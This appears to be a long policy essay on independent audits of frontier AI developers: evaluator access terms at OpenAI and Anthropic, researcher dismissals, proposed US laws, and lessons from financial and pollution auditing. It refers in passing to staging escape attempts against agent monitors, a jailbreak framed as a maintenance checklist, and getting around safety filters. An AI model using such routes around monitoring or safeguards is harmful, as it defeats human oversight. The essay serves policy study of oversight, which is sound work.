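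Apollo will publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

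Suppose Osterby audits Larkfield under the same terms. A night-shift worker says her manager told her to close alarms without reading them when more than 50 are waiting. Osterby cannot publish this on her word. It can ask Larkfield for an attestation or check the logs. If the logs show staff closing 300 alarms in ten minutes, Osterby can report that, though the logs would not prove a manager gave the order. If Larkfield has withheld the logs on security grounds and also refuses to attest, Osterby can report only that it asked about a matter Larkfield would not confirm.

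The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong or hold grudges, and a financial auditor would also look for other evidence before relying on an accusation. But a careful auditor can corroborate a claim without giving the accused company a formal say in whether it appears. The rule is least satisfactory when the employee's account is the only evidence, as it often would be for pressure from a manager or an objection that nobody wrote down.

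| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Apollo at OpenAI, from November | METR at Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Two, accompanied on site | Six, for four months | Six, with laptops and office space |
| **Scope** | The system for monitoring agents | Agreed models, periods and questions about subversion | The company's risks, incidents and practices |
| **Off limits** | Material outside the monitoring exercise | Information withheld for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture |
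| **Conversations with employees** | Some technical staff | Staff chosen by OpenAI; attestation or independent proof needed to publish | As with a colleague, outside the excluded categories |
| **Publication** | A broad summary, with redactions that the evaluators could not disclose | Two reports; Apollo can explain the effect of redactions | No veto; METR can challenge redactions publicly |

Critics compared the November terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. She said outsiders need to interview staff because "they help you find your blind spots". Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had a say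 over much of what the evaluators would investigate and had set different terms for each. It also cited a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on assurance, said the access covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

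Both accounts can be true. An evaluator with training data and checkpoints can investigate Apollo's four claims far more deeply than one with an ordinary account. But an employee can talk to colleagues without permission and follow a clue to a different model or month, and on those points the November terms fall clearly short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz largely agreed. He welcomed the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily, and hoped the pilot would lead to the stronger commitment. He also noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord but didn't mention Altman's pledge.

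Anthropic gave METR better terms than OpenAI gave Apollo, but its terms are not better for every evaluator. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so its position is weaker than Apollo's at OpenAI. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement that a company "has embedded evaluators" unless they also know the terms.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him orally that it had dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done or when. He wrote that talking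 to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next.

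OpenAI rejected these accounts. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's position that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that its investigation had confirmed this, that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It did not publish details.

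The public evidence does not show who is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz thought the company's description could fit anything from a pretext to a breach that left it no choice but to fire them. He also thought the company could have legal or ethical reasons for its silence, but he leaned towards scepticism because of earlier disputes over departures from the company.

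Whatever the true reason for the dismissal, an employee who sees a well-known colleague lose his job after months of contact with METR may tell evaluators less. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

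The terms Apollo announced in November give evaluators a clear procedure but may not reassure a worried employee. If someone not on the approved list approaches an Apollo researcher, the researcher must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, so the company would learn that the employee had something to say. METR had asked in October for developers to allow private staff interviews, which would avoid this problem. An accrediting authority could require such interviews in any audit that covers a company's decisions.

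### A legal right of access

OpenAI and Anthropic could offer different terms because no federal law set them. For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act would replace much of this bargaining with a duty to give licensed verifiers access. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a verifier would have access to unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time". PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, describes the duty as one of timely access.

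Under such a rule, Larkfield could not limit Osterby's audit to agreed models and months, or withhold logs because they were commercially sensitive. Osterby would have access to unredacted records, but it might have to read the most sensitive ones on Larkfield's premises and leave without copies.

The bill would also require a verifier that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The referral would reach someone with authority much faster than a public report, which may be delayed for weeks by negotiations over redactions.

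A good accreditation scheme would require both a right to see evidence and a right to publish findings. A verifier with complete access could still report only to the government, in which case a hospital or an insurer would learn little. For those readers, METR's agreement with Anthropic may be more useful than a stronger right of access without a right to publish.

### The security objection

Wide access creates dangers, even if developers sometimes exaggerate them. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its architecture, such as its size. An evaluator who can inspect the safety filters learns how to get around them, and a dishonest one could use a version without safeguards to help carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators also work for several companies and may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.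 OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, and companies worry that evaluators working inside their buildings could take secrets to rivals.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes no sensitive information was obtained in either incident, but a nonprofit that holds secrets from several leading developers would still be an attractive target.

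Developers and evaluators have several answers, which suit different kinds of evidence.

A clean room is a controlled place where evaluators can study material but cannot take it out. Clean rooms work well for documents and source code. OpenAI's summer pilot used a similar arrangement. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors in other industries routinely accept escorts and on-site reading rooms.

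A developer or an accrediting authority can reduce the risk from individuals by screening an evaluator's staff, and the evaluator can reduce it by limiting what each of them knows. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, so that a leak from one person would expose less. An authority that vetted staff once for all developers would also stop companies from using their own vetting to keep out people they disliked.

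Secure remote access lets evaluators study a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators can request activations or run fine-tuning through an interface. Accounts can expire automatically, and a log can record every operation. These arrangements address much of the concern about theft of the weights, though evaluators could still infer some design details from the results.

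Cryptographic methods can protect developers' secrets as well as the test questions that evaluators need to keep from developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites a confidential biosecurity benchmark on which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also cites an arrangement under which, in the words of Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But Charnock and colleagues say that these methods must become more efficient on large computations, and that secure enclaves, which are protected areas of computing hardware, still require all the parties to be online at once.

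Most of the other measures let the developer follow the investigation as it happens, a drawback that discussions of security tend to overlook. The developer can do this if evaluators use its laptops under its escort and it logs every file they open. Larkfield could see that Osterby had started reading the records of the supplier's test environments and tidy them up before Osterby asked about them. An accreditation scheme could require someone other than the developer to keep the access logs, and let the developer see them only after the audit or if there is evidence of a leak.

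Security is also a stronger reason to limit what auditors publish than what they see. A working escape method could be dangerous in a public report but quite safe to show to a few vetted people in a locked room. Developers therefore have good reason to redact some material from public reports, but that reason rarely justifies withholding the material from all outsiders.

### Researchers without accreditation

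Many useful discoveries will come from people who have no contract, licence or equipment from the developer. They can usually only query the released model. Anyone can download, inspect and fine-tune open-weight models, but the most capable models are generally closed.

Even querying a model can get these researchers into trouble. A graduate student might suspect that Larkfield's public agent will help plan a break-in at a water company if the request is written as a maintenance checklist. To find out, she has to ask for help that Larkfield's terms of use probably forbid. Larkfield could close her account or threaten to sue her. If it did neither, a university lawyer could still advise her to drop the project.

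A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from such lawsuits if they met certain conditions. The reports by Bommasani and colleagues and by Brundage and colleagues both support this protection. The conditions would have to distinguish the student from a criminal who, once caught, claims to have been doing research. A law could require her to test only her own accounts or systems she has permission to use, keep records, tell Larkfield promptly, and give it a reasonable time to respond before publishing. What she publishes would also have to leave out details that would let others repeat the attack.

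Protecting the student from lawsuits would not be enough if Larkfield could still close her account after an awkward question. A fuller safe harbour would also stop developers from suspending researchers who meet its conditions, and might let researchers appeal to somebody outside the company. Developers could fairly object that their automated systems cannot easily tell the student from an attacker. She could register the project and her account number in advance, as long as registration did not require the developer's approval.

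For the same reason, accreditation should not be one of the conditions, even though protecting only accredited auditors would be simple to administer. Those auditors mostly work under contracts that already authorise their tests, so they need the protection less than the student, who has no such contract. She also doesn't depend on Larkfield for invitations to its offices, so she could publish a finding about the company without risking future access.

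## Who pays the auditor and what independence requires

Osterby has more to lose than the student if it annoys Larkfield. Larkfield chose Osterby, pays its fee and decides whether Osterby will see the next model. Larkfield might also hire Osterby's best tester next year, and it may have paid another tester in shares when she worked at Larkfield. These ties can affect an audit without anybody lying. Osterby's staff make hundreds of small decisions, such as how long to keep trying an escape technique that has failed twice, or whether to call a 47% detection rate a serious weakness or an area for improvement. People who want to keep a client can settle most of these questions in its favour and still believe that each decision was reasonable.

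Brundage and colleagues see the same pressure in current evaluations, which are voluntary for developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

Small evaluators are especially vulnerable to losing a client. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. A firm of 20 people that loses a client providing a third of its income may have to lay off six or seven of them.

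Shares in a developer can compromise an assessor's independence even after she has stopped working there. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that some assessors will come from AI companies and usually cannot sell their shares for some time. If an Osterby tester holds $2 million of Larkfield shares and a critical report would lower their price by 5%, the report would cost her $100,000.

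### Why banning result-dependent fees is not enough

A common rule forbids developers from tying an auditor's fee to its findings. This prevents a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor still knows that the developer can hire someone else next year.

Suppose Larkfield pays Osterby $1 million for a yearly audit, whatever the result, and Osterby hopes to do four more. The contract complies with the rule, but if a critical report makes Larkfield 30 percentage points more likely to replace Osterby, Osterby loses an expected $1.2 million in future fees, which is more than it earns from the audit itself.

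Osterby could not easily replace Larkfield because there are so few frontier developers. A reputation for toughness might win it other clients, but the other developers might also prefer a gentler auditor. A contract that Larkfield could not cancel for several years would give Osterby more protection, at least until renewal approached.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a different payment system can change audits comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants. About half stayed under the existing system, in which each plant chose and paid its own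 auditor. For the others, the experiment changed several things at once:

- A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Independent technical teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

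Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the tiny particles in smoke, whereas back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at plants under the new one, so the difference came largely from the incentives rather than the honesty of particular firms.

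The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread among plants. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

The experiment changed these features together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central fund could not expect an 80% fall in false reports.

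### What AI auditing could copy

Central payment is the easiest part to copy because, with only a handful of developers, a fund would manage just a few contracts a year. The fund would also need to copy the fee level, since an auditor paid a low fixed rate would save money by staging easy escapes instead of difficult ones.

Back-checks would work for the parts of an audit that produce a repeatable result. A second team could rerun 20 of Osterby's 200 staged escapes if Larkfield were required to keep a copy of the agent and the monitoring as they were during the audit. Adequacy audits rest largely on expert opinion, so they don't produce a repeatable result to check. Paying auditors for accuracy in these audits would be risky because they could earn the bonus by guessing what the checker would probably think.

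Random assignment would be harder with so few firms. If a yearly draw gave each developer one of four auditors, Osterby would have a 76% chance of auditing Larkfield again at least once in the next five years. Larkfield could not punish Osterby by hiring a rival, but it could make the next audit slow and unpleasant. Conflicts of interest would also shrink the pool. If two of the four auditors had helped design Larkfield's controls, only the other two could be drawn. Matching auditors' specialities to the work would shrink the pool further.

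The law required Gujarat's plants to undergo audits, and the auditors had the backing of a regulator that could penalise the plants. A lottery for assigning AI auditors would need a similar legal duty and a regulator with similar powers. Otherwise, Larkfield could refuse to admit any auditor it disliked, and the draw would be little more than a recommendation.

With so few developers, it would also be hard to tell whether a reform had worked. Suppose four developers stayed under the old system and four moved to a new one, and auditors wrongly passed three in the first group and one in the second. Even if the reform had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the reform's favour about a quarter of the time.

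### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis worked in nearly the opposite way to Gujarat's reformed system. Banks that turned home loans into bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds. A bank could ask several agencies how they would rate a bond and then hire the most generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities that received this rating that year, 83% eventually lost it.

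Competition made this worse because an agency that tightened its standards could lose the job of rating the next bond to a rival. No outside body routinely repeated the agencies' work as the back-check teams did in Gujarat, so many errors became apparent only when borrowers stopped paying. The agencies' official recognition may have encouraged investors to rely on the ratings.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistake made with credit rating agencies. The comparison is imperfect because the agencies also misjudged the housing market for reasons unrelated to their fees. But a few large banks supplied much of the agencies' mortgage business, and AI auditors would depend on an even smaller group of clients.

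### The rules now written

| | Fee for the audit | Other ties between auditor and developer | Who chooses the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 813** | Reasonable market rate; cannot depend on the result | Agency must consider how an IVO manages conflicts and whether the client controls it | Developer |
| **California AB 1405** | Reasonable pay is not in itself a conflict | No relationship likely to impair independence; no auditing of one's own work; limits on some job moves | Developer |
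| **FRONTIER Act: compliance auditors** | Cannot depend on the result | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Developer |
| **FRONTIER Act: licensed IVOs** | Left to regulations | Independence from the AI industry; detailed rules left to regulations | Developer, from among licensed IVOs |

SB 813's payment clause does little to stop auditors from being lenient in the hope of repeat work. If developers prefer lenient auditors, the market rate may be the price of a lenient audit. In the text reproduced by GovBuddy, the agency must also consider whether an IVO has "operational or management dependence" on the client, but this does not obviously cover an IVO that earns 80% of its income from one developer. The agency could still limit how much of its income an IVO earns from one developer, because it must also consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgement.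 The IVOs' yearly reports would help the agency enforce that limit.

AB 1405 is broader and prohibits an audit if the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that people would reasonably expect to impair its independence. Much would depend on how this standard is interpreted. For example, in mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict.

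If the law were already in force and covered this work, Accenture would have to decide whether its other business was likely to impair its independence. The final text on CalMatters does not require an auditor to clear its conflicts beforehand. Accenture could argue that separate teams do the two jobs, but a customer might reasonably reply that both teams work for a firm that gains when Anthropic's sales rise.

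The FRONTIER Act's ban on mutual financial interests is clearer. It would stop either Larkfield or Osterby from owning part of the other. But it might not apply to the tester with $2 million of Larkfield shares, because the interest is hers and not her employer's. The compliance report would at least have to disclose her conflict.

This ban covers only compliance auditors. For licensed IVOs, which have the more demanding task, the U.S. House text leaves most of the rules to the Under Secretary. These rules must require reporting on an IVO's funding and revenue, and require the IVO to check its own staff and leaders. The regulations could therefore be stricter than the ban or much weaker.

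The bill does contain something like Gujarat's back-checks, as the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. For this to work well, a different IVO should do the extra assessment, but the bill does not require this. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates public programmes for Congress, would also report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are from the industry.

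### The evaluators' own standards

Evaluators have written their own voluntary rules. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other organisations founded in December 2025. It sets "minimum operating conditions" and includes questions about conflicts of interest and the conditions of an evaluation. SecureBio answered these questions after testing OpenAI's model Astra, and disclosed that it had narrowed its assessment and received even less time than OpenAI had agreed to. Readers could then give the results less weight, but the disclosure did not get SecureBio more time.

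The September 2026 letter signed by more than 200 researchers and evaluators opposes letting developers own evaluators or tie their pay to results. It calls on companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. It also suggests that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff.

Admitting several groups could reduce the pressure to soften a report. Osterby's reputation would suffer if it played down a weakness that another group described in full. This would work best if a developer could not quietly drop the more critical group the following year, but a voluntary letter cannot prevent a developer from doing so.

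### How evaluators are funded now

Most evaluation organisations rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a small field, mostly of nonprofits, that has suddenly become important to a very rich industry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model".

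METR accepts free use of AI companies' products, including the computing power this consumes, but says it does not otherwise take payment from them. It has acknowledged that the free use and its work with unreleased models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Refusing fees does not make METR fully independent of developers. If a developer stopped cooperating, METR would lose no cash income, but it would have less to evaluate and would have to pay for some of what it now gets free.

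Publicly funded auditors still depend on developers. Britain's AI Security Institute reports annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, which makes it much larger than METR or Apollo Research. It does not need developers' fees, but it needs their cooperation to test a model before release.

### Other ways to pay

**Philanthropy** lets evaluators investigate subjects that no developer would pay for. But Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support auditing on the scale now needed. A donor who provides most of an evaluator's budget can also influence the evaluator, and might own shares in a developer. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that no single funder should be essential to an evaluator and that AI companies should have no seats on its board. The first condition is hard for a new organisation to meet, since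 it may have only one willing donor.

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to want an accurate audit. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention for this reason. In an early example, local businessmen responded to an 1865 boiler explosion at a German brewery by founding an association that both inspected and insured steam boilers.

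An AI catastrophe would fit this model less well. If an insurer covered Larkfield for losses up to $500 million, it would lose the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one. It would have little financial reason to pay for an audit that made the larger disaster less likely, unless the audit also reduced ordinary claims. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that AI risks are more global and more likely to affect many companies at once than the risks car insurers cover. They argue that insurance would need strong liability laws, since a developer has less reason to insure against harm it would never have to pay for.

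Large customers such as hospitals and banks could also pay, since they have reason to want an honest report. But each would benefit from an audit someone else bought, so many would probably wait for others to pay.

**With a pooled industry fund**, developers would not pay their own auditors directly. Siegel-Singh proposes a fund with contributions from companies and governments, and Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they used in 2025, this would raise about $10 million to $50 million from each of the top companies. Even the lower figure would pay for several of the AAL-2 audits that Brundage and colleagues price at $1 million or more. The fund might therefore run short of skilled auditors before it runs short of money.

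Under this plan, an independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide who qualified as an assessor, and choose and pay the assessor for each job. It would consult companies and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected way for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. They would rotate assessors who work with a single company.

Under such a fund, Osterby would have much less reason to worry about displeasing Larkfield, because Larkfield would have to persuade the fund's managers before Osterby lost any work. But all the contributors might want gentler audits and could press for them together. A developer could also stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a bad report. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, bring the founders together and provide the first money. This would speed up the launch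 but give the industry considerable influence over the fund's original rules.

A compulsory levy would prevent developers from withdrawing their money. Brundage and colleagues note that even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing, and that either an industry body or an independent one could administer it. They do not recommend a payment model because there is little evidence on how well each one works. This caution is reasonable, but the Gujarat results support having a body that does not answer to developers hold the money and choose the auditor.

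**State assignment** would complete the separation between auditor and developer if a public authority used the levy to pay auditors and decided which developer each one audits. The authority could choose at random among qualified auditors without conflicts of interest, and have a second auditor check a sample of the work. Larkfield would have no say in Osterby's next job, and a legal duty to admit the assigned auditor would stop Larkfield from using access to reward auditors who please it.

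Osterby would then depend on the authority, which might have interests of its own. A government that uses Larkfield's models, or wants Larkfield to stay ahead of foreign competitors, may not welcome a critical report. The authority could better resist government pressure if it had a budget fixed for several years and had to publish each assignment and its reasons for excluding any auditor from the draw. An Osterby employee might still hope for a job at Larkfield, so the authority would also need a waiting period for staff who want to move to a company they have audited.

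## What financial auditing shows

American accountants already work under several of the rules that reformers want for AI auditors. Congress imposed the strictest of these rules in 2002, after one of the largest accounting firms failed to stop a large fraud. AI proposals copy this system more often than any other. Brundage and colleagues, for example, propose an inspector of AI auditors.

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish accounts every year and hire an independent accounting firm to give an opinion on them. The company prepares the accounts under common rules, so "revenue" means roughly the same thing at every company. State boards license the accountants. The auditor judges whether the accounts are right in all material respects, meaning they contain no error large enough to mislead a reasonable investor. Investors can sue the auditor over a misleading opinion,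 though they often have to prove more than carelessness.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026), the board registers accounting firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines offenders. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget.

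### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships it had left out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen could have lost far more than the audit fee by auditing strictly.

Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman, puts more weight on how Andersen made decisions. According to Ho (2026), in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*, he said that Andersen gave the partner in charge of each audit the final word. The firm's technical experts told the Enron partner what the correct accounting was, and he ignored them. The two explanations are compatible because the partner who could overrule the experts also had a valuable client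 to keep.

Accounting firms had until then reviewed one another's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB to inspect them instead, and made three other changes that matter for AI:

- Auditors may not sell their audit clients bookkeeping, financial system design and certain other services.
- The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years.
- A committee of independent directors, called the audit committee, hires, pays and oversees the auditor in place of the company's managers.

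Under these rules, Osterby could not design Larkfield's monitoring and then audit it, and Larkfield's head of product could not choose the auditor. But Larkfield would still pay Osterby, and Osterby could keep the contract indefinitely by changing the lead partner. Logothetis mentioned that Ernst & Young has audited Coca-Cola for 100 years.

### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller firms every three years. In 2025 it reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors picked 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits because they looked risky and 12 at random, and that a team studying particular topics picked the other four. Inspectors read only part of each audit.

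The most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. In one audit of a consumer goods company, Deloitte did not test any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record revenue in some business units. The fault is similar to certifying Larkfield's monitoring without testing the supplier's environments. The consumer goods company's accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors often cannot tell, because they see the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures but not its internal books.

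Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these deficiency rates for the six largest firms:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deloitte** | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| **EY** | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| **KPMG** | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| **PwC** | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four together** | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| **BDO** | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| **Grant Thornton** | 54% | 48% | 33% |

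Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures probably overstate the share of all audits that are deficient, since inspectors mostly choose risky ones. They are still high for a profession with detailed standards and more than 20 years of public inspection.

The Big Four's sudden improvement has drawn suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025 instead of 8%. Firms can challenge a draft report before publication, and one law firm wrote in July that there had "never been a better time" to do so successfully. The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the process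 is confidential.

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB also warns that it inspects a different mix of audits each year, so its results may not be comparable from year to year. The rate has also been low before. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* puts the Big Four's rate at 12% in 2020, before it rose to 26%. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether the auditors have become more careful or their inspectors more lenient.

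### Whether inspections improve audits

Research that does not rely on the inspectors' own verdicts is better evidence of whether inspections work. The PCAOB must inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but some governments have refused to let it in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors open to inspection with those whose governments kept inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began.

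The reduction in manipulated earnings is hard to explain if auditors issued more warnings only to protect themselves. Investors also seem to value inspections. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) estimates that after an auditor received a report with no deficiencies, its clients raised extra outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets.

Inspection frequency may matter too. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* compares small and midsize audit firms and finds that those inspected every year do significantly better audits, and charge higher fees, than those inspected every three years. If an AI regulator copied the PCAOB's 100-client threshold for annual inspection, every AI auditor would fall into the three-year group, because there are far fewer than 100 frontier developers.

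In interviews cited in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, auditors complained that the deficiencies inspectors identify are typically differences in professional judgement. This complaint would be stronger in AI, where experts have fewer agreed rules to judge by. Still, *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* concludes from several recent studies that inspections improve audits, while acknowledging that the model has strong critics.

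### The FTX auditor and the limits of punishment

FTX was a private cryptocurrency exchange, so the PCAOB did not inspect its audits. Its auditor, Prager Metis, was the 59th largest accounting firm in the country. The SEC (2024) alleged that Prager had not properly checked whether it had the competence and resources for the job and, most seriously, had failed to understand the risk from FTX's relationship with Alameda Research, a hedge fund that FTX's chief executive controlled. CFO Brew's *SEC settlement airs dirty laundry of former FTX auditor Prager Metis* (2024) quotes the allegation that the partner in charge "fundamentally did not understand" the client's industry.

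Prager agreed to pay $745,000 over these audits without admitting or denying the findings. It also accepted limits on taking new audit clients and had to hire a consultant to review its procedures. FTX's investors had lost billions of dollars, and Scholl calls the fine insubstantial. The case shows what can go wrong when accountants judge for themselves whether they understand an unfamiliar technology, as California's AB 1405 lets them do.

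Prager also settled a case over more than 200 engagements in which its contracts had clients indemnify it, or cover certain of its losses. The SEC's position was that an auditor with such a contract is not independent. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for licensed AI verifiers would not make them beholden to developers, because it would come from the law rather than the client. But like indemnification, it would weaken their financial reason to be careful. Some protection may be necessary, because one disaster could bankrupt a small auditor. Capping liability at, say, ten times the audit fee would still expose an auditor to a financial loss.

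Regulators also hesitate to use their harshest penalty. The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market's value. Andersen's clients left it after Enron, which reduced the five giant firms to four, and Scholl says that governments have since deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business. An AI regulator would be even less able to lose a firm. If four verifiers served two developers each and one lost its licence, its two clients would have to find a replacement among the other three, and conflicts of interest might rule some of those out. The regulator might therefore avoid making findings that would oblige it to revoke a licence under the FRONTIER Act. It could more easily impose limits on new clients, like those Prager accepted.

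### The PCAOB under political pressure

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced four of the board's five members (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the board, 9.4% less than the year before. The board has since adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

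The PCAOB's new chairman, Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that under him the board has proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. In August 2026 the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). The SEC is hiring its own team to pursue auditors, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the main responsibility for punishing them may be moving to the SEC.

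Some of this may be sensible. The SEC's chief accountant said that firms delay PCAOB cases because the law keeps those cases confidential until they end, and the SEC does not have that problem. A former EY partner also knows where audits tend to go wrong. The board still inspects firms, and in September it won a federal case that two anonymous auditors brought after it began disciplinary proceedings against them.

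AI reformers can learn from how little the PCAOB's design protected it. The board sits outside the civil service and does not depend on Congress for its annual funding, yet the SEC changed most of its leadership and cut its budget within a few weeks. The FRONTIER Act's licensing office would be even easier to weaken because it would have no dedicated funding.

### Where the comparison breaks down

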